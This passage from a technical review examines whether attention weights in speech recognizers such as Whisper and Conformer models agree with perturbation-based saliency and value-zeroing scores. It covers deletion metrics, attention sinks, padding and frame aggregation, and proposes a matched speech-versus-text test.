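The reversal happened in layer 10. In an example recording, the vectors that self-attention added there had an average length of 60, against 23 for the residual connection, so the reversed order outweighed the original one. To locate the relevant sound in the original recording, Schmitt and colleagues measured how strongly a tiny change in each input frame would affect the probability of each token. These gradients followed the original time order even in a reversed model, where they placed word boundaries with an average error of 72 milliseconds, compared with 56 in a model with normal order.

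Complete reversal is unlikely in most recognizers. It never occurred when Schmitt and colleagues added a CTC loss, which forces the frames to follow the order of the text. Papi and colleagues also trained their models with CTC losses. Schmitt and colleagues did not expect reversal in a standard transformer encoder such as Whisper's either, because an uninterrupted residual connection runs from the input to the output.

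Smaller shifts occur even with CTC. Zeyer, Schlüter and Ney (2026), in *Gradient-Based Speech-to-Text Alignment for Any ASR Model*, tested a CTC recognizer for live speech that placed word starts 415 milliseconds late on average in spontaneous conversation. That delay is longer than the average word in the French recordings.

### Saliency maps from masked spectrograms

Papi and colleagues needed a reference that did not depend on attention weights. They used the saliency maps that Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024), in *SPES*, had developed for models that write text one token at a time. The method works as follows for each token:

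1. Divide the spectrogram into small patches of neighbouring points with similar energy, using 400, 500 and 600 patches per second of sound for three levels of detail.
2. Mask about half of the patches at random and run the model again with the same decoder prefix.
3. Measure how much the probabilities of all possible next tokens change.
4. Repeat this 20,000 times with different random masks.
5. Give each patch the average change over all the runs that masked it.

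The measure of change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{P'(v)}$$

where $P(v)$ is the original probability of token $v$ and $P'(v)$ its probability after masking. If masking changes the probabilities of two candidates from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.37. If nothing changes, it is zero.

Random masks can identify an important patch even though each run masks others too. Suppose there are three patches. Masking A and B gives a divergence of 2.0, masking B and C gives 0.2, and masking A and C gives 2.2. The average over the runs that masked each patch is 2.1 for A, 1.1 for B and 1.2 for C, so A scores highest although no run masked it alone. Like truncation, masking several patches at once can reveal a cue that two words share.

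The masked points are set to zero, which after normalization is the average energy of the recording. Fucci and colleagues had trained their models on spectrograms with parts masked in the same way, so these zeros are less unusual for the models than zeros inserted between their layers.

KL divergence measures how much the probabilities changed, but not which word became more likely. A spectrogram patch could score highly because masking it makes the model switch from *livres* to *livre*, or because masking it makes the whole word unintelligible. *The Unheard Alternative* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues) addresses this with contrastive explanations, which identify the parts of the spectrogram that made the model choose one output over a specific alternative.

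SPES also produces a map for the decoder prefix by setting the embeddings of earlier tokens to zero. Fucci and colleagues describe this as the approach of value zeroing, although zeroing the embeddings also changes the attention weights. Together, the spectrogram and prefix maps showed that some tokens depend little on particular sounds. The spectrogram maps were diffuse for punctuation and for *years*, which the model often predicted from a preceding number.

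Cross-attention weights cannot show this difference, because they sum to one for a comma as well as for a spoken word. Papi and colleagues compared the weights only with the perturbation-based map for the audio, so their results do not cover the text prefix. In the French homophone study, Whisper's decoder apparently takes most of its information about grammatical number from that prefix.

### How well the maps agree

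Papi and colleagues tested three models, each with a Conformer encoder and a transformer decoder. One transcribes only English. The other two, from the FAMA family of models trained on public data, transcribe English and Italian and translate between them. The researchers tested the models on about three hours of English and six of Italian from EuroParl-ST, a collection of European Parliament speeches. They used Whisper only as a reference for accuracy. Its word error rate on the English speeches was 10.6 percent, compared with 9.5 percent for the English-only model.

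Cross-attention has no frequency axis, so they reduced each saliency map to one value per token and encoder frame, the highest saliency within the frame's time span. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the two maps across all pairs of tokens and frames in each recording, and averaged the results. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means no linear relationship.

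In the English recognizer, correlations for single heads ranged from −0.02 to 0.52, and the lowest were in the first two of the six decoder layers. Averaging the eight heads of the top layer gave a correlation of 0.588, higher than that layer's best single head (0.517), so the heads seem to cover different parts of the relevant sound. Averaging over all layers gave 0.577.

Papi and colleagues then repeated the masking on the encoder's output, setting each frame's whole vector to zero with 70 percent probability. The resulting second map shows which encoder frames the decoder depends on, regardless of where the information in those frames came from. The table gives the correlations of both maps with cross-attention averaged over all heads and layers.

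| Model | Task | Input saliency | Encoder-output saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| English recognizer | English transcription | 0.577 | 0.752 |
| Smaller FAMA model | English transcription | 0.633 | 0.706 |
| Smaller FAMA model | Italian transcription | 0.539 | 0.594 |
| Smaller FAMA model | English to Italian | 0.549 | 0.659 |
| Smaller FAMA model | Italian to English | 0.485 | 0.519 |
| Larger FAMA model | English transcription | 0.621 | 0.718 |
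| Larger FAMA model | Italian transcription | 0.544 | 0.573 |
| Larger FAMA model | English to Italian | 0.551 | 0.683 |
| Larger FAMA model | Italian to English | 0.492 | 0.633 |

Cross-attention matched encoder-output saliency better in every case. But two of the larger model's layer-averaged correlations look swapped. In its other two tasks, averaging the layers gave a slightly higher correlation with encoder-output saliency than the best single layer. For translation from Italian, the average gave 0.633, far above the best layer's 0.553, and for Italian transcription it gave 0.573, well below the best layer's 0.619. If the two averages were exchanged, both would be slightly higher than the best layer's correlation, as in the other tasks.

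Cross-attention is also an attractive substitute because saliency maps are slow to compute. On a single GPU, the English recognizer transcribed the test recordings in about 2.5 minutes, while computing the saliency maps took about 27 hours.

### Does cross-attention explain half of the output?

Papi and colleagues conclude that cross-attention captures about half of the input's relevance (49 to 63 percent in the FAMA models) and 52 to 75 percent of the relevance of the encoder's output. These percentages are the correlations multiplied by 100. The usual way to turn correlations into shares is to square them, and by that measure cross-attention accounts for only 24 to 40 percent of the variance in input saliency and 27 to 57 percent in encoder-output saliency.

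Even the squared correlation does not measure how much of the relevant sound the attention weights cover. Suppose a token depends equally on four frames out of ten, and cross-attention puts all its weight on one of those four. All of the attention falls on relevant sound and covers a quarter of the relevant frames, but the correlation is 0.41 and its square is 0.17.

An attention map can also correlate highly with a saliency map while missing an important cue. Suppose that, in a 500-frame recording, saliency is 1 for the 20 frames of the target word, 0.5 for the 5 frames of its determiner, and 0 elsewhere. An attention map that weights the target's frames equally and ignores the determiner still has a correlation of 0.97 with the saliency map. Correlation is therefore a poor test of whether attention captures the kind of cue that distinguishes *livre* from *livres*.

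The correlation also depends on how the analyst removes the frequency axis. When Papi and colleagues averaged the saliency values across frequencies on their development data instead of taking the highest, the English recognizer's correlation dropped from 0.572 to 0.459, although the model, its attention weights and the full saliency maps were the same. The results support a moderate to strong agreement between cross-attention and saliency, but the "half" figure depends partly on how the correlation is calculated.

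### Estimating the effect of encoder mixing

Papi and colleagues attribute the higher correlations at the encoder's output to context mixing. If the encoder moves information between frames, cross-attention should match the frames the decoder receives more closely than it matches the original sounds. They put the effect at 6.6 to 16.7 percent, which matches the drop in correlation from encoder output to input in the smaller FAMA model, but the drop in the English recognizer is 23 percent.

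Mixing probably contributes to this difference, but the two saliency maps also differ in other ways. The input map starts with time-frequency patches and reduces them to single values, while the encoder-output map has one value per frame from the start. The masks cover about half of the input but 70 percent of the encoder's output. A masked patch also resembles what the model saw in training, whereas a zero vector in the encoder's output may not. Any of these differences could change the correlation even without mixing in the encoder.

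A more direct test would trace each encoder frame back to the sounds that influenced it, for example with the Jacobian measure of Meng and colleagues, and reassign the frame's attention weight to those sounds. If the reassigned weights matched input saliency as closely as the original weights match encoder-output saliency, encoder mixing would account for the gap.

Cross-attention's correlation with encoder-output saliency also stays well below 1. Mixing in the encoder cannot explain this, since both maps refer to the same frames. One likely reason is that raw attention weights do not account for the length of the value vectors. Another is that the decoder mixes information across tokens. When generating *livres*, it can use acoustic information that cross-attention retrieved for earlier tokens and self-attention passed on. Masking an encoder frame also removes this indirect contribution,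 which the cross-attention weights for the current token do not include.

### Removing the most important sound

Correlation measures agreement between two maps, and either could be wrong. The deletion metric tests each map separately. It ranks the parts of a recording by the importance the map assigns them, replaces them with zeros in steps of 5 percent, starting with the most important, and records the word error rate after each step. The score is the area under the curve, on a scale of 0 to 100. A good map scores high because removing the parts it ranks highest raises the error rate quickly.

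For the English recognizer, cross-attention scored 41.2, saliency reduced to one value per frame scored 52.9, and the full saliency map scored 91.3. The first two are the fair comparison because both rank whole frames. With the full map, the test can remove the most important frequencies of every word in the first few steps, which is impossible when ranking whole frames, so much of the difference between 52.9 and 91.3 comes from the map's finer resolution. If the error rate rose in a straight line from the recognizer's normal 9.5 percent to 100 percent, the score would be about 55, so neither ranking of frames did especially well. Papi and colleagues report no score for removing frames in random order, so it is unclear how far 41.2 is above chance.

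The test also favours saliency maps that come from masking the spectrogram with zeros, because it masks the same way. But matching the mask does not guarantee a high score. When Fucci and colleagues masked single points instead of patches, the deletion score on a different set of recordings was 71.4, compared with 92.5 for SPES. A second test that replaced the sound with noise, for example, would show whether saliency still scores higher than cross-attention.

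The usefulness of attention can change with the task, as it did in an anti-spoofing system, a model that tries to distinguish genuine speech from fake or replayed speech. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) compared the system's cross-attention with the effect of interventions and found a correlation of 0.62 in one test condition and −0.28 in another, though the negative value could easily be due to chance. In the second condition, attention consistently favoured a component whose removal made the system more accurate.

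### Evidence from Whisper in 2026

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published reply to Papi and colleagues, and nobody seems to have repeated their comparison on Whisper. *Listening with Attention* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It compared eight explanation methods on Whisper-large-v3 using a deletion measure (lower is better). Raw cross-attention scored 0.58, slightly better than masking continuous stretches of time (0.60) and better than three general-purpose explanation methods (0.65 to 0.72). The paper's own method, which favours concentrated heads and also uses gradients and ablations, scored 0.45.

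This does not contradict the finding that saliency beats cross-attention, because Ranjan and colleagues did not include SPES. The difference between 0.58 and 0.60 is smaller than the variation they estimate between runs (0.03 to 0.07). The scale is also unclear. They say they rescaled each measure by its minimum and maximum across all methods, which should give the best method 0 and the worst 1, but the published scores run from 0.45 to 0.72.

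Zeyer and colleagues compared cross-attention with input gradients for estimating word timing in Whisper. The table shows the average error in milliseconds, first for read speech and then for spontaneous speech.

| Model | Cross-attention | Gradients at the input |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-base | 51 / 62 | 51 / 75 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 42 / 49 | 55 / 53 |
| CrisperWhisper | 33 / 47 | 60 / 59 |

Cross-attention did as well or better in every case, though Zeyer and colleagues had used hand-marked boundaries to select its eight best heads. In Whisper-large-v3, taking the gradients three-quarters of the way up the encoder reduced the errors to 33 and 39 milliseconds, lower than those of cross-attention. Zeyer and colleagues chose this depth because it worked best. Gradients at the input include the influence of neighbouring sounds that the encoder mixes in, which could blur the word boundaries.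 Gradients may also become noisier as they pass through more layers.

CrisperWhisper illustrates that attention weights can time words accurately without necessarily showing which sounds affect the model's output. *Noise-Robust Forced Alignment for Spontaneous Speech* (2026) describes how its developers changed the tokenizer and trained the cross-attention weights to match word times from the Montreal Forced Aligner. CrisperWhisper's attention-based times were more accurate than those of Whisper-large-v3, but its gradient-based times were slightly worse. The training seems to have moved the attention weights closer to the word boundaries without concentrating the model's sensitivity to sound in the same way. The two models differ in more than this training, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

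Cross-attention can also understate how precisely a model can locate words. *Where Words Begin and End* (2026) reports an average error of 41.2 milliseconds on TIMIT for a Whisper model, using the three of its 640 heads that best matched human boundaries. After the same model was trained on human word boundaries to give times with its timestamp tokens, its error was 10.5 milliseconds, compared with 19.1 for the Montreal Forced Aligner. Some of that precision may come from the new training, but the encoder clearly preserved enough timing information for the decoder to learn to report it.

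## Whether attention and intervention scores disagree more in speech than in text

Raw attention did a poor job of identifying the cue word both in BERT and in the French recordings. It could still be a worse guide in speech than in text, but showing that takes a matched comparison. Take one target word and list how much attention it pays to each of the other words in its sentence in one layer. Then list an intervention score, such as value zeroing, for the same words in the same layer. The agreement between the two lists is their rank correlation $\rho$. The claim is that, averaged over the same sentences,

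$$\bar{\rho}_{\text{speech}} < \bar{\rho}_{\text{text}}$$

Comparing speech with text requires matching sentences, because the agreement between attention and intervention scores depends on content. A sentence with one decisive word may produce clearer scores than one in which many words matter a little. A low correlation in speech doesn't by itself show that the scores disagree more in speech, since the correlation in text may be just as low.

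No study found by October 2026 directly tests whether attention and intervention scores disagree more in speech than in text. The closest is *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026), which compares the attention of Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that accepts both speech and text, on spoken and written versions of 100 test questions. At the position where the model chooses its answer, it took more tokens to account for 90 percent of the attention in speech than in text. The median speech-to-text ratio was 2.20 in layers 7 to 21 and 3.74 in layers 23 to 28.

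These ratios measure how widely attention spreads, not whether it falls on the positions that matter. A spoken question also uses more tokens than a written one. If it were four times as long, even a ratio of 3.74 would mean attention covered a slightly smaller share of the input than in text. Within speech, the spread of attention did not clearly separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Evidence from separate studies

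The remaining evidence is indirect, because each study covers only speech or only text.

| Study | Measures compared | Model | Modality | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnar and Zuidema | raw attention and blanking out words | six-layer transformer | text | rank correlation of 0.69, −0.11 and 0.29 in the first, third and last layers |
| *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* | raw attention with rollout and blanking out words | BERT | text | rank correlation of −0.10 (pre-trained) and −0.07 (fine-tuned) |
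| *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* | attention norm with rollout and blanking out words | BERT | text | rank correlation of 0.19 and 0.14 |
| Mohebbi and colleagues | raw attention and value zeroing | wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper | speech | figures only, no correlation |
| Papi and colleagues | cross-attention and masking the spectrogram | Conformer encoder with transformer decoder | speech | Pearson correlation of 0.49 to 0.63 |
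| Papi and colleagues | cross-attention and masking the encoder's output | the same models | speech | Pearson correlation of 0.52 to 0.75 |

Attention appears to agree better with interventions in speech than in BERT, but the two results use different statistics, so this does not necessarily contradict the claim. Suppose that attention gives five words the scores 0.80, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02, and an intervention gives them 0.80, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. The scores agree on the important word and differ only on words that hardly matter, so the Pearson correlation is 0.99 but the rank correlation is 0. Papi and colleagues chose Pearson because the order of features with scores near zero is largely arbitrary.

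The speech correlations were also calculated over all pairs of tokens and frames in a recording. Each transcribed word has its own stretch of sound, so two maps can correlate well just because both place every word at roughly the right time. The BERT figures come from ranking words for a single masked position, so no such alignment can raise them.

Another difference is that Papi and colleagues reduced the effect of attention sinks. They left out the tokens that mark the beginning and end of a sentence, and rescaled the attention weights frame by frame so that a frame to which every token attends would not dominate the result. The BERT evaluation kept its special tokens.

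The most relevant comparison is between the two studies that used value zeroing. In both, the attention norm was closer to value zeroing than raw attention was, so including the value vectors improved agreement in speech as well as in text. Raw attention failed in different ways, giving the cue less weight than random scores did in BERT and being nearly uniform in the French recordings. Without a correlation for the speech models, we cannot tell which failure is worse.

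### Why the gap could be larger in speech

Words in the French recordings span 19 frames on average, and many of these frames contain similar information. Removing one may change little even if removing all of them would have a large effect. Attention weights on individual frames cannot show this difference.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes the same limitation in text. It presents a simple model trained to predict, from a language model's attention weights, the effect of removing parts of the input. The predictions are competitive with those of a method that needs much more computation because it performs new ablations for each example, so attention weights contain a good deal of information about interventions once the heads are weighted suitably. But they miss the effects of interactions between tokens. These interactions should be more common among the frames of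 a spoken word than among the words of a sentence.

Speech also contains silence, which can attract attention without adding words. Yang and colleagues measured this by adding up each head's attention from one phoneme to another and comparing the total with what the frequency of the two phonemes would predict:

$$P[m,n] = \frac{P'[m,n] - P_U[m,n]}{P_U[m,n]}$$

Here $P'[m,n]$ is the observed share of attention from phoneme $m$ to phoneme $n$, and $P_U[m,n]$ is the share expected from how often the pair occurs. The correction matters because a long pause receives a lot of attention even from a head that attends evenly. After the correction, every position in some heads still attended to silence more than expected, while other heads attended to it less than expected. In one head, speech positions attended to silence and silent positions attended to speech.

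Attention to silent frames makes attention and intervention scores disagree only if those frames contribute little. Alastruey and colleagues also saw silences in their norm-based maps, but left the meaning of these patterns to further research. HuBERT's silent frames contain information about the speaker, so they may affect other frames even if they contain no information about grammatical number.

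### Padding

Whisper pads its input with much more silence than a typical recording contains. A five-second sentence fills 250 of the 1,500 frames, so evenly spread attention would put 83 percent of its weight on padding.

Within one head and for one attending frame, padding reduces the weights on all words by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. But averaging over heads can change them. Suppose one head splits its attention between two words 80 to 20 and puts 90 percent of its weight on padding, while another splits it 20 to 80 and puts only 10 percent on padding. The average over both heads is then 26 to 74, compared with 50 to 50 without padding. The model itself also adds up the heads after padding has reduced their weights, so value zeroing would reflect much of the same shift, and padding need not make the two scores disagree about words.

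Calculating the correlation over all frames can even overstate agreement. Suppose two scores are unrelated within the five-second sentence, each with a standard deviation equal to its mean, and both are zero in the padding. Their Pearson correlation over all 1,500 frames is 0.45, only because both scores are higher in the speech than in the padding. If attention were high in the padding and the intervention score low, the correlation would fall instead.

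A model can learn to ignore padding. *Connecting Speech Encoder and Large Language Model for ASR* (2023) used a separate attention module to pass the output of Whisper's encoder to a language model. The module learned to ignore the end of the sequence because it was usually padding in training, and as a result it often dropped words from long recordings. Whisper's own attention may behave differently.

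Removing the padding may be the simplest solution, but it changes how the model under study behaves. *Moonshine* (2024) confirms that Whisper's architecture can process shorter inputs, although its tests indicate that Whisper was trained only on segments of exactly 30 seconds. *NPUsper* (2026) found that Whisper invented text more often on short recordings without padding, and that its error rates fell as the input approached 30 seconds.

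Padding can also affect self-supervised encoders. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, compared WavLM Base's vectors for 500 recordings with and without zero padding. At layer 4, the mean relative deviation was 0.31, and it rose to 0.44 for recordings trimmed of silence at both ends. The cause is the first convolutional layer, which normalizes each channel over the whole input, including the added zeros. Masking the padding in the transformer's attention reduced the deviation but did not remove it, because the mask does not affect the convolutions. Processing recordings one at a time avoids the problem.

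### Why the gap could be smaller

In speech encoders, both attention and influence are often local. Yang and colleagues found that many of the most important heads attended to nearby frames, and Meng and colleagues measured Jacobians and found that influence dropped quickly with distance. If both scores are high for neighbouring words and low for distant ones, they will agree well, perhaps better than in a text model that attends over longer distances.

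Such agreement could come from distance alone. The partial correlation removes the part that distance explains:

$$\rho_{av \cdot d} = \frac{\rho_{av} - \rho_{ad}\,\rho_{vd}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{ad}^2)(1-\rho_{vd}^2)}}$$

If attention and value zeroing correlate at 0.7 with each other and at −0.8 with distance from the target, their partial correlation controlling for distance is only $(0.7 - 0.64)/0.36 = 0.17$. Most of the apparent agreement would then come from distance and would not show whether attention can identify a cue among words at similar distances. The French sentences are especially prone to this problem because the determiner is usually next to its noun.

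Text models also have uninformative positions, such as BERT's separators. Just one such position can considerably reduce the agreement between attention and intervention scores. The table shows invented scores for a separator and five words.

| Position | Raw attention | Value zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| Separator | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Cue word | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Second word | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Third word | 0.05 | 0.12 |
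| Fourth word | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Fifth word | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The two scores rank the five words in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1 without the separator, compared with 0.14 when it is included. Leaving out the separator also raises the cue's share of attention from 0.20 to 0.50.

The two studies that used value zeroing normalized their scores over different sets of tokens. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* included all tokens, even the separators, while Mohebbi and colleagues normalized the French encoder scores over words and left out pauses and padding. Attention sinks therefore counted against raw attention in BERT but not in the speech encoders.

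### Attention sinks in speech models

The clearest measurements of attention sinks in speech recognizers come from components that process text. In *Outlier Reduction with Gated Attention for Improved Post-training Quantization*, Wagner, Baumann and colleagues (2024) examined self-attention in the decoder of Whisper-large-v2. In one head of layer 31, most of the attention weight fell on the prompt token that tells the model to transcribe, but that token's value vector was so small that the head added almost nothing to the result. They report similar patterns in all decoder layers and heads. Kobayashi and colleagues found the same combination of large weight and small value vector for BERT's separator tokens.

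Wagner and colleagues also trained smaller versions of Whisper with a gate, a set of learned factors between 0 and 1 that multiply the output of the attention block. The gate lets the model add nothing without directing attention to a sink. In the version with 24 encoder layers, average kurtosis, which measures how extreme the largest activations are, fell from 105.4 to 42.8. Before compression to 8-bit numbers, error rates were similar with and without the gate. They did not compare raw attention with value zeroing in the gated and ungated models, which would directly test whether sinks cause the two scores to disagree. If sinks do, the scores should match better in the gated models.

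*Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* measured how much attention each token received in a language model adapted for speech recognition. The sinks, tokens that received disproportionate attention, were the first token, markers around the audio and video, and tokens of the written prompt. The later sinks' vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the first token's. Turning these vectors toward that of an ordinary neighbouring token removed the sinks, and turning an ordinary token's vector toward the first token's created a new sink. This is strong evidence that the direction of a token's vector makes it a sink.

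The later sinks may also make recognition less accurate. Training the model to avoid them lowered its word error rate from 12.92 to 11.50 percent when the audio was shortened by a factor of 32, but hardly changed it at a factor of 4 (from 2.62 to 2.61 percent). A sink that contributes little directly can therefore still affect recognition by drawing attention away from speech, an effect that value zeroing does not measure.

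*XLSR-Transducer* (2024) borrowed the idea of attention sinks from language models, whose first tokens often act as sinks. It let a live speech recognition model attend to the first few frames of a recording as well as to recent ones. No one seems to have measured sinks inside speech encoders yet.

Sinks also differ across text models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traced the sink at the start of the input to several components of GPT-2, but models that lack one or another of these components also have sinks. A difference between BERT and wav2vec 2.0 could therefore come from their architectures rather than from the modality.

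### How aggregation creates disagreement

Analysts also have to combine frames into words, and this step can create disagreement by itself. Suppose one word has 5 frames, another has 20, and the target gives each frame an attention weight of 0.02. The average weight is 0.02 for both words, but the total is 0.1 for the short word and 0.4 for the long one. Mohebbi and colleagues averaged attention over a word's frames but removed all of them at once for value zeroing.

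The example assumes that the target's own vector has length 1 and that all frames of a word share one value vector, also of length 1. It also assumes that the target's vector and the two words' value vectors are at right angles to each other, and that nothing else contributes to the output. The output is then $(1,\ 0.1,\ 0.4)$. Removing the short word gives $(1,\ 0,\ 0.4)$, at a cosine distance of 0.004 from the original output, and removing the long word gives $(1,\ 0.1,\ 0)$, at a distance of 0.071. The table shows the normalized scores.

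| Score | 5-frame word | 20-frame word |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Summed attention | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Averaged attention norm | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Value zeroing | 0.06 | 0.94 |

With a slightly higher weight of 0.025 per frame, the short word would rank first by averaged attention and still rank second by value zeroing. This disagreement comes from averaging rather than from the attention weights themselves, because averaging discards the number of frames, which value zeroing takes into account. If each word had one token, the average and the sum would be identical and the problem wouldn't arise. Written words that a tokenizer splits into pieces have the same problem, but usually much less.

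The sum is easy to obtain from the average. In the notation of the French study, where $\mathcal{J}$ is the set of frames of the contributing word,

$$\mathrm{Attn}_{\text{sum}}(i,j) = |\mathcal{J}| \cdot \mathrm{Attn}(i,j)$$

Summing attention weights does not make them equivalent to value zeroing scores. In the table, the long word's total attention weight is four times the short word's, but its value zeroing score is more than 16 times as high, because cosine distance grows roughly with the square of a small change. This affects a Pearson correlation more than a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores.

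Averaging alone cannot explain the results of the French study. The attention norm used the same average over frames and heads as raw attention, yet it largely agreed with value zeroing. Value zeroing also identified the cue even though determiners are short. The lengths of the value vectors are a more likely explanation. However, the agreement that Mohebbi and colleagues describe concerns how the cue's share changes across layers, so the two scores could still rank the words of a sentence differently.

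Speech also requires choices that text does not, such as how to reduce a saliency map to one value per frame. When Papi and colleagues took the maximum over frequency but the average over time, the correlation with cross-attention was 0.565, almost as high as with the maximum over both. Nearly all of the drop they saw when averaging over both therefore came from the frequency axis, which text does not have.

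### A fair test

A fair test would use the same sentences in spoken and written form. The French homophones are suitable, but masking the target in the written version, as in the BERT experiments, would make the text task harder. A speech recognizer receives /livʁ/ and lacks only the number, whereas a text model would also have to predict the word. The written version should instead use one shared token for *livre* and *livres* and leave the determiners unchanged. Both models would then have to choose the spelling from the same information.

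The models should be encoders with the same number of layers, heads and dimensions, trained from scratch on the same sentences. A third model could receive the written sentences with each token repeated for as many frames as the word lasts in the recording. Its input would be as long and repetitive as speech but contain no sound, so comparing it with the other two would separate the effect of length from that of modality.

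An easier first step would be to use one existing model that accepts both speech and text. *Do Spoken Language Models Hear Speech as They Read Text?* (2026) already compares attention maps for recordings and their transcripts within the same model. It adds the correct emotion label to the input to see how attention connects the label with the rest of the input. However, such models usually pass the sound through a separate encoder, so information from different frames is mixed before it reaches the language model.

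For each target word and layer, the analyst would calculate value zeroing, the attention norm and raw attention, with one version of the attention scores summed over frames and another averaged over them. The main result would be the rank correlation between raw attention and value zeroing over the other words in the sentence, averaged over sentences. The analyst should also report the Pearson correlation, the partial correlation controlling for distance, and all results with and without silence, padding and special tokens. For Whisper, the analyst would do better to keep the padding in the input and exclude it from the scores.

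A single rank correlation over eight other words is very noisy, with a standard deviation of about 0.38 when the scores are unrelated. Averaging over 1,000 independent sentences would reduce the standard error to about 0.012. The difference between speech and text would then have a standard error of about 0.017, small enough to detect a difference of 0.05. With only 50 sentences, that standard error would be 0.08, which is too large.

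Testing untrained copies of all the models would show how much the two scores agree without learning. In an untrained speech encoder with nearly even attention, summed attention would mostly follow word length. Value zeroing scores would also tend to be higher for longer words, so the two could agree closely even though the model has learned nothing about context. The repeated-text model should show the same effect, while a model with one token per word should not.

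Different results would point to different causes.

| Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| lower agreement in speech with averaged attention but not with summed attention | aggregation |
| the gap disappears without silence, padding and special tokens | attention to positions that are not words |
| the gap also appears in repeated text | long and repetitive input |
| untrained models show the same gap | architecture or scoring |
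| the gap appears only in trained speech models and survives the controls | a difference in how the model learned to process speech |

Only the last result would clearly support the claim that attention is a worse guide in speech because of the modality itself.

Value zeroing could be at fault too, so the test needs a check that uses neither attention weights nor value vectors. *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features* (2023) provides one by masking each word's audio in turn and measuring how far the probability of a chosen output falls. Here, that output would be the correct spelling. This extends the French study's silencing experiment to every word in the recording. For the text model, the word's token would be blanked out instead. Because the resulting score covers the whole model, the analyst would have to combine the attention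 and value zeroing scores across layers before comparing them with it.

Masking whole words is also better supported than masking arbitrary stretches of sound. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) found that standard methods for scoring parts of the input are generally unreliable in speech, except for word-aligned perturbation in tasks that depend on words.

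An unreliable intervention score would lower its agreement with attention even if attention were equally good in both modalities. If the true correlation were 0.6 in both, and the intervention score had a reliability of 0.9 in text and 0.5 in speech, the expected correlations would be $0.6\sqrt{0.9} = 0.57$ and $0.6\sqrt{0.5} = 0.42$. Recording each sentence with several speakers would help estimate this effect. If the intervention scores for the same words varied widely between speakers, low agreement would be weak evidence against attention.
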